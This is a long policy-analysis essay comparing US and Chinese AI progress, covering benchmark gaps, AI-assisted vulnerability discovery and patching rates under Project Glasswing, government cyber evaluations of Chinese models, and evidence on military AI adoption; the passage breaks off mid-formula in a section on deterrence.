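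But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put it behind GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier, while a score at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's best model on that day. These extremes are unlikely, but the American scores are uncertain too, and a single model can easily appear some months closer or further away than it is. The seven-month average over three years is much more reliable than any one comparison.

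The same index can also produce two estimates of how many months a gap represents. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. But the frontier rose from 150 points for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At that pace, 8 points take nearly seven months rather than four. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, though this is not quite a comparison between countries.

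The four months are counted from the date when a closed model first reached the open-weight models' current level. The 8 points are the gap that the open-weight models still have to close. When American companies release several strong models in quick succession, the gap in points grows at once, but the delay in months, which is the usual measure, may not change until later. If American progress had doubled in speed in December 2026 while Chinese progress stayed the same, a Chinese model released the following spring would still have matched an American one from about seven months earlier, because that American model would predate the acceleration and the Chinese model would follow the old pace.

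CAISI also compares a Chinese model with American models whose release dates are known. The eight-month lag it found for DeepSeek V4 Pro is at the high end of the estimates from 2026. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

Stanford's 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, contrasts the 2.7% gap with a 17% gap in 2023 and concludes that American leadership has weakened.

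Expressing the gap as a percentage of Arena points is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without a single vote changing. The useful figure is the 39-point difference, which under the standard formula for such ratings means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That advantage is small, but many of the questions people ask are easy enough for both models, so Arena is a good guide to which model users like but a poor guide to which can finish the hardest work.

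Different measures can give very different results for the same model, as they did for Kimi K3. It took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July 2026, and NDTV reported that no Chinese model had led it before. But a joint American and British assessment found that its cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the newest American models. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* concluded after the release that China remained around six to eight months behind.

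A single test can mislead in the same way. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* pointed out that CyberGym was only one measure of such skills and that Mythos was still comfortably ahead elsewhere. Because there are dozens of tests, a model that is half a year behind overall will probably lead on at least one.

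By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 points in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had scored 47. The American lead would be 38% by Stanford's method of calculation. Part of the difference from Stanford's own figure comes from the choice of tests. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes up facts. The 18-point gap can't be converted into months without a record of when American models reached 47 under the new method.

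### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American labs often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead.

The adjustment is a personal estimate by ChinaTalk's author, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Two months in America's favor seems reasonable because Chinese labs have fewer chips and need new releases to attract customers and investors. But Anthropic observed in May that Chinese labs were also starting to keep their best models proprietary, so the adjustment may shrink.

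Whether to adjust the lead for unreleased models depends on the purpose. The adjusted figure is better for judging who will build the next model first, because a lab can use an unreleased model for its own research. But an unreleased model has no effect for businesses and most government users until they get access to it.

### The gap in December 2026

The best estimate of the gap between released models is about six to seven months. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 that far behind Claude Opus 5.5. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* described Chinese labs in December as having been around six months behind for some time. Published estimates from the autumn start at three months, and the more pessimistic forecasts for China reach nine. Adding ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models makes the gap eight or nine months.

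The lead is probably widening. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 since Epoch AI's comparison, and the new rules on remote access are already affecting Chinese companies' plans. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. The large companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips to soften the effect, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are more exposed. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

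A lead also cannot grow by more than one month per month, and it grows that fast only if the follower stops improving. Starting from a seven-month lead in December 2026, the United States could not be 24 months ahead before May 2028, even if no Chinese lab made any progress until then.

For the American lead to reach 24 months at the end of 2028, Chinese labs would have to spend two years covering ground that American labs covered in seven months, which is less than a third of the American pace. For a 12-month lead, they would only have to slow to about 80% of that pace, covering 19 months of American progress in the same two years. As a rough comparison, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the time between its major releases could roughly double if it lost all its foreign computing power. If every Chinese lab took twice as long between major models, and each model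 improved as much as before, the lead would reach 19 months at the end of 2028. Longer intervals usually allow larger improvements, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

The lower end of scenario one is therefore achievable if the new restrictions hold and the defenses against distillation keep working. The upper end would require Chinese progress to nearly collapse, or American research to accelerate strongly in a way that Chinese labs could not share.

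### What a month is worth

The value of a month's lead depends on how fast models improve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the follower moves along the same curve n months behind, the leader can handle tasks 2^(n ÷ 3.6) times as long.

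| Lead | Leader's task length compared with the follower's | Follower's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 4 times | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 times | 16 minutes |

The two scenarios are much further apart when measured by the length of task each country's models can complete than when measured in months. With a four-month lead, both countries have models that can finish a long day's work. With a 24-month lead, the leading country's model can do more than three working days of programming in a single task, while the other country's model succeeds only half the time on a 15-minute task.

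The conversion probably overstates the practical difference today, because METR mostly tests software work. ChinaTalk identifies programming as the field where Chinese labs have copied most and are closest to American ones. The ability to do longer tasks is also of no use to a customer who only needs short ones. For a two-hour job, a model seven months behind may do just as well and cost much less.

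When AI progresses faster, a lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage. If time horizons doubled every seven months, a seven-month lead would let a developer's models complete tasks twice as long as its rival's. At the current pace, the tasks would be nearly four times as long. This helps explain how a lead of the same length could matter more in 2028 than it did a few years earlier.

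It also means that a model several months behind in 2028 could be extremely capable. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 expects two or three more years of the trend to produce AI that can do work that takes people months or years. If the doubling continued for another 24 months, the leader's time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours. A follower seven months behind would have a time horizon of about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

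## Cybersecurity in the two worlds

In scenario one, defenders in the United States and other democracies use advanced AI to shrink the "attack surface", the set of points where an intruder could get into a system, before China has equal tools. In scenario two, Chinese military hackers gain enough access to foreign infrastructure to disrupt critical services. Anthropic writes that democracies then "enjoy no security advantages over China in AI", even though they developed the technology first.

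The last claim goes further than the scenario's premise. American models are still a few months ahead in scenario two, so defenders have at least that much time. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can repair their software.

### The race to repair

Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed yet. A model that finds them lets defenders repair them and attackers break in through them. The outcome therefore depends on how soon defenders get such a model, how long repairs take, and how soon an adversary has a model that finds the same flaws.

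Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January 2028 that finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders get it at once and repair half of the remaining flaws every six months. With a four-month lead, China has an equal model in May 2028, when about 630 flaws are still open. With an 18-month lead, it has one in July 2029, when 125 are open. If L is the lead, d the delay before defenders get the model, and h the time they need to repair half of the open flaws, then:

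share still open = 2^(−(L − d) ÷ h)

| Time to repair half of the open flaws | Still open after a 4-month lead | Still open after an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63 | 0 |
| 6 months | 630 | 125 |
| 24 months | 891 | 595 |

The extra 14 months make the most difference in the middle row. If defenders repair half the flaws within a month, they are fairly safe even with the short lead. If repairing half takes two years, Chinese hackers find most of the flaws unrepaired in both cases.

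A delay in access does more harm when the lead over China is short. Developers may restrict a dangerous model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If everyone else must wait three months for access, a four-month lead leaves them one month to fix their flaws, and 890 of 1,000 are still open when China catches up. With an 18-month lead, the same delay raises the number of open flaws only from 125 to about 180.

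Each new generation of models also restarts the race, because it finds flaws the last one missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February that the length of security tasks the best models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the leader's models can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's with a four-month lead, and 14 times as long with an 18-month lead.

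### Mythos Preview, Glasswing and Firefox

Anthropic's main evidence that AI can help defenders this much is Project Glasswing. Since 7 April 2026, the program has given companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so they can fix their software before attackers have similar tools. It began with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare. One of the flaws the model found was 27 years old, according to CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point*, and 99% of the flaws it found were still unfixed at launch.

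The paper's figures come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times as many as in an average month that year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* adds that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

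Firefox shows that defenders can sometimes repair flaws nearly as fast as a model finds them. But it is a favorable case, because Mozilla employs its own security engineers, controls the code and can send updates directly to users. In a footnote to his ChinAI critique, Jeffrey Ding also reads Mozilla's account as evidence that many of its systems were already fairly secure.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". He is right that it had competition, since AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured in both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month. But AISI's tests and Mozilla's results make the jump itself hard to dispute. Schneier's other complaint, that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, is a more serious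 problem for scenario one.

### How fast repairs have gone

Glasswing partners repair their own products without publishing a full count, so outsiders can follow only Anthropic's separate search through open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
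| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A week later the security company VulnCheck published a harsh review of the same data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Those add up to almost exactly Anthropic's total for reported flaws, so the two disagree only about how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

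According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the figures differ because VulnCheck counts the entries Anthropic labels "fixed" in its ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject, just as Anthropic has an interest in Mythos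 looking useful.

Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. By November they had patched 532 more, or roughly 100 a month. If Anthropic reported no new flaws and that pace continued, 91% of the 4,458 open flaws would remain after four months and 60% after 18. These shares are close to those in the slowest row of the table above, in which neither lead is long enough.

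The estimate is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports are only weeks old, and the share of patched flaws has doubled since May even though the number of reports has tripled. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that do not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

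False alarms also slow the repair of real flaws, because the same few people have to read every report. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, reports that developers have repaired 80% of his 120 findings, and he attributes this to checking each one before sending it. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits its pace. In May it said serious flaws took about two weeks to repair on average, but that average can only include flaws already repaired, which at the time were 75 out of 530.

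For scenario two, a patch is only an intermediate step. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed, and a power company stays exposed until it updates its own machines. None of these counts measures the delay between a patch's release and its installation.

The number of publicly recorded flaws has risen sharply. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the main public catalog by 9 November, compared with roughly 48,000 in all of 2025. It could attribute only 442 of this year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, so Anthropic's search accounts for very little of the increase.

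### How soon Chinese models catch up

AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it estimates the gap at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations than short tasks. It also warns that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the leap that Mythos Preview made.

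In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Most of the results below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the American average in the first row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
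| Score for turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence about well-guarded infrastructure. The institutes call the assessment preliminary, and their overall rating of Kimi K3 is based only on the browser test.

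The flaws that Mythos Preview found in April become dangerous when a Chinese model can find them too, even if American models have improved again by then. The time available for repairs therefore depends on how long Chinese models take to match Mythos Preview, not on how far they trail the newest American model. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Glasswing began. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

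Other tests show a wider gap. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Still, 2026 looks like a partial trial of the four-month case. VulnCheck checked Anthropic's ledger on 8 September, shortly after GLM-5.3 came out, and found only 202 flaws labelled "fixed".

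The trial has not visibly produced the damage described in scenario two. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 recorded flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This is only mildly reassuring, because a military that secretly enters a foreign network has good reason to keep the flaw it used out of public records.

Chinese developers may also hold back some of their models' abilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed security-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced its score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Criminals who download the model get the weaker version. But Moonshot had also trained a similar model without those restrictions for comparison, so tests of public models can understate what a Chinese lab could give its government.

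### Whether Beijing would have first access

Anthropic's claim that the Chinese Communist Party "would have had first access" to a Mythos-level model from a Chinese lab describes a case in which China has overtaken the United States. The paper's introduction warns of that outcome, but its detailed description of scenario two puts Chinese models a few months behind American ones. The assumption that the party gets first access to Chinese labs' models still matters in both scenarios, because the adversary's time in the race depends on when Chinese hackers get a model, not on when a Chinese lab finishes it.

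China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry. Ding accepts that this gives Anthropic's claim "some validity", because the rules might require a lab to tell the government about flaws that a Mythos-like model found.

He doubts how far the rules reach. According to a study he quotes, they do not make clear who counts as a provider of network products, or how closely a researcher must be tied to one before the law applies. They also set no severity threshold for reporting flaws. The study questions whether the ministry could handle the number of reports the law seems to demand, and it found that Chinese researchers still help disclose flaws. A model that produces tens of thousands of candidate flaws would make the ministry's problem much worse, but an intelligence service would need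 only a few good ones.

A duty to report flaws also doesn't require a company to hand over the model that finds them. The government could still get the model by asking for it, buying access or pressuring the company, and a Chinese lab would find it hard to refuse. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding flaws, which suggests that Beijing sees their strategic value.

The value of early access would depend on how the lab releases its models. If it publishes the weights as soon as a model is ready, American defenders can download them too, and the Chinese government gains days or weeks. If the lab keeps the model private, as Anthropic believes Chinese labs increasingly do, the government could have it for months before anyone outside China can test it. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible, but it relies more on the Party's general power over companies than on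 the reporting rules.

### Whether AI favors attack or defense

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026) interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users, and he agrees. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. But Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end such attacks, and Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

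Ding refers to a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which offers a way to reconcile these views. They argue that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and both sides have equally good models that search independently and find any given flaw with probability p. If defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find, the number that attackers can use is:

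usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Share of found flaws that defenders repair | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| 12% | 10 | 47 | 80 |

When defenders repair every flaw they find, better models help attackers at first but later help defenders, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows about. Defenders gain this later advantage only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. Below that level, every improvement in the models leaves attackers with more usable flaws. Firefox seems to repair more than half, while the open-source projects in Anthropic's count have repaired only 12% so far.

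This complicates scenario one, in which a long lead and better models make democracies safer almost automatically. In the formula for the repair race, only the ratio of the lead to the repair time matters once defenders have the model. Repairing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the lead, and it also protects against criminals and other governments that use open-weight models. Anthropic works on repairs through Glasswing and its support for open-source maintainers, but all three policies in its paper concern chips, copying and exports, and none would speed up software repairs.

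## Military power in the two worlds

Both scenarios include large claims about military power, although hacking is the only military use of AI they describe. In scenario one, America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression, while in scenario two the balance of power shifts toward China.

Anthropic describes two ways better AI models strengthen a military. An army can use them to pick targets, coordinate drone swarms and break into networks. AI also speeds up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI grows into a lead in other military technologies.

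Using AI to speed up weapons research is a slow, indirect route to military power. Suppose a weapon takes ten years, three for research and seven for design, testing and production. If AI makes the research three times as fast, the weapon still takes eight years. To deliver it by 2028, AI would have to speed up testing and production too, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it would. Faster research could matter a great deal in the 2030s, but the military claims about 2028 depend almost entirely on direct military use of AI.

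### What the Chinese military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its plan for AI "intelligentization". In 2020 Xi Jinping listed it as the last of three steps toward a world-class military by mid-century. The first step, mechanization, supplies modern weapons, and the second, informatization, connects them and collects their data. Intelligentization uses AI to process the data and automate the weapons so commanders can act faster.

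*The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals and newspapers. The researchers found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, and many articles about AI in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI for faster combat decisions and cooperation among drones. They caution that published research may not match what units do.

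The PLA's requests to companies are better evidence of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, support targeting, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for cheap experiments. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that a request does not show whether a company delivered a working product or whether any unit adopted it.

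Anthropic goes beyond the evidence cited here when it describes DeepSeek models as "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles". A Reuters investigation published in The Jerusalem Post found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognize targets or fly in formation. In one patent filing, Beihang University describes using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions when it targets small drones and light aircraft. A patent filing does not show that a system has been deployed, and OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war* notes that the extent of deployment is a state secret.

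Newer records have the same limitation. Two House committees reported in November that the PLA had specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" in a cyber training range. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The Chinese defense company CETC is more confident. It says China has mature technology for swarms of identical drones and is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment, according to Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. CETC has an interest in making Chinese technology look good, but it admits that gaps remain in coordinating different machines across air, land and sea.

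Chinese military writers also worry about a shortage of realistic combat data and about officers who do not understand AI. The PLA has long complained that many of its officers struggle to judge a situation or make decisions on their own. It hopes AI will compensate for this, but officers with poor judgment may fail to notice when the AI is wrong. Gertz, in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*, quotes an assessment that mandatory political oversight could also make Chinese units slower than forces that delegate more.

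The PLA has easy access to civilian technology. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that nobody can reliably separate Chinese chip customers from the military, because Beijing deliberately connects the civilian and military sectors. American models can reach the PLA too. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems.

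### American military adoption in 2026

The Pentagon publishes more about its own use of AI. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by July. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that it had about half a million "power users" by September.

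User numbers are a weak measure of military strength, but some units report large time savings. A Pentagon team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at their base built an AI agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team relies on trained users to bring such tools to other units.

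Access to the best models is uneven. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools in August, but only for unclassified work and after months of security testing. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok arrived the same day.

Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon is a more striking example. In February the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September. America can therefore lead in AI while its military does without some of the leading models. Anthropic's paper, published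 two months after the designation, does not discuss this possibility.

These figures do not show which military is ahead, because the Pentagon counts users while the evidence on the PLA is mostly requests and research. Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in models does not guarantee that its military will deploy AI better than the PLA.

### "In weeks, not years"

Anthropic argues that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". In a footnote to his ChinAI critique, Ding identifies Anthropic's source as a discussion of the war in Ukraine. His description matches *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. There the analyst Samuel Bendett said the cycle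 for developing and testing unmanned systems had shrunk from years to weeks, "and at most several months".

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly military technology can change. The Strategist reports that in 2022, new battlefield technology there lasted about seven months before it was replaced, but by early 2025 it lasted barely four to six weeks. CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* quotes an account of products going from prototype to the front line within weeks.

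But Ukraine achieved this under unusual conditions. It was fighting for survival with cheap, expendable drones, and CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* reports that the government simplified procurement and turned to private companies. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russia's fast cycle as modifying a drone already in combat. Neither case involves an army fielding a new frontier AI model.

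The AI in these drones is also much simpler. A small chip reads the camera image, locks on to a target the operator has approved, and steers the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation can often reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. But Ukrainian engineers often build on open-source vision models, which any army can download, so this advantage does not require a lead in frontier AI.

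Some evidence in the transcript points the other way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that AI was so difficult that Ukrainian developers found a simpler answer to jamming, a drone connected by fiber-optic cable. Bendett added that each drone in a so-called swarm almost always has at least one human operator.

A timeline of "weeks" is more believable for hacking, because software doesn't have to be manufactured, but the US Army is moving cautiously even there. Army Cyber Command began developing AI agents in April 2026, and six months later it still kept a human in the loop for all their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

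### Electricity and the case for slow diffusion

Ding's main counter-evidence is historical. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, those that many parts of an economy can use, and found that all spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, which attract less attention than new weapons.

The public evidence on AI fits this pattern so far. The clearest Chinese examples are in supply management and training, and many of the American ones are in reporting, recruiting and network maintenance. These uses can add real strength, since an army that moves supplies faster can fight longer, but they are far from an overwhelming advantage.

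Ding also disputes that China would adopt military AI faster than the United States. In a forthcoming paper, he measures how efficiently each country shares technology, facilities and personnel between its civilian and military sectors, and finds that China lags significantly. The PLA's procurement requests give this finding some support. Many require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes young companies, though the PLA has made exceptions for DeepSeek's models. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that civilian-military integration can also fail in the United States.

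Anthropic's best reply is that AI may be the first such technology that can help with its own adoption. Ding accepts that self-improving AI could speed up both development and diffusion, but he doubts it would remove the need to reorganize. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product. For a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor output, and their main job became designing the environment in which the agents worked. A reader commented on Ding's post that he had dismissed self-improvement too quickly. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, and warned in June of a breakthrough perhaps two years away, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

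Armies will probably not need decades to adopt AI. Electrification required new wiring and machinery, while a model can run on computers and networks that armies already own. GenAI.mil reached more than half of its intended users in about seven months. But AI that improves itself would not shorten a flight test or train a drone crew, and an army that receives a new model every few months has to repeat its tests for each one. Months seem a realistic time for adoption in office work and hacking, and years for weapons that commanders must trust with lives.

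### From a better model to military dominance

Amodei argued in September that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies" if they took the lead, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military dominance. Someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the war. The same question applies to the American advantage in scenario one.

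Timing is one part of the answer. If L is the American capability lead in months, and A and C are the months that America and China need to field a new capability, then:

American head start in the field = L + C − A

| Time needed to field a new capability | With a 4-month lead | With an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month in both countries | US 4 months ahead | US 18 months ahead |
| US 12 months, China 6 | China 2 months ahead | US 12 months ahead |
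| US 36 months, China 18 | China 14 months ahead | Level |
| US 18 months, China 36 | US 22 months ahead | US 36 months ahead |

The top row shows a conflict in Anthropic's argument. If both countries field new capabilities within weeks, China can save only weeks by adopting faster, which is too little to overcome a lead of several months. The balance can shift toward China, as it does in scenario two, only if the American military is slow to adopt and China's is much faster. Anthropic could argue that only China would field them that quickly, but the paper offers no evidence for this, and Ding's comparison suggests the opposite.

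A head start matters only if the weaker model cannot do the job. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. A model seven months behind might be clearly worse at planning a long cyber operation but just as good at recognizing a tank.

An army also needs enough machines to run the model on. Bondar put Ukraine's output at two million drones in 2024, and both sides in that war still depend heavily on small Chinese drones. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that industrial weaknesses often make American weapons orders of magnitude more expensive than the systems they face. Better software can make each drone more effective, as the Ukrainian figures suggest, but an opponent with ten times as many drones could still have the advantage.

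Finally, the opponent will adapt. Armies in Ukraine can field new technology quickly, but it soon stops working. To support its claim of an overwhelming advantage, Anthropic would need to name a capability that China lacked, show that the United States could field it in quantity during the lead, and explain why China could not counter it cheaply. The paper comes closest with Claude Mythos Preview and hacking, but it makes no comparable case for drones, missiles or ships.

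### Whether a large lead deters or provokes

An advantage deters only if the other side knows about it. A government can parade its missiles, but if it demonstrates that its AI can break into a particular network, the network's owner can fix the flaw. Some of the American advantage would therefore have to stay secret and would deter less than Anthropic implies. China would also still have nuclear weapons, which would limit what the United States could do with any lead in AI.

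A growing lead can even give the weaker side a reason to act early, which political scientists call a preventive motive. Suppose Chinese leaders believe they would win a conflict today with probability p₀ and a later one with probability p₁, and that they will have to make concessions as their chances decline. If V is the value of what is at stake and K is the extra cost of fighting now, then acting early pays when:

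(p₀ − p₁) × V > K

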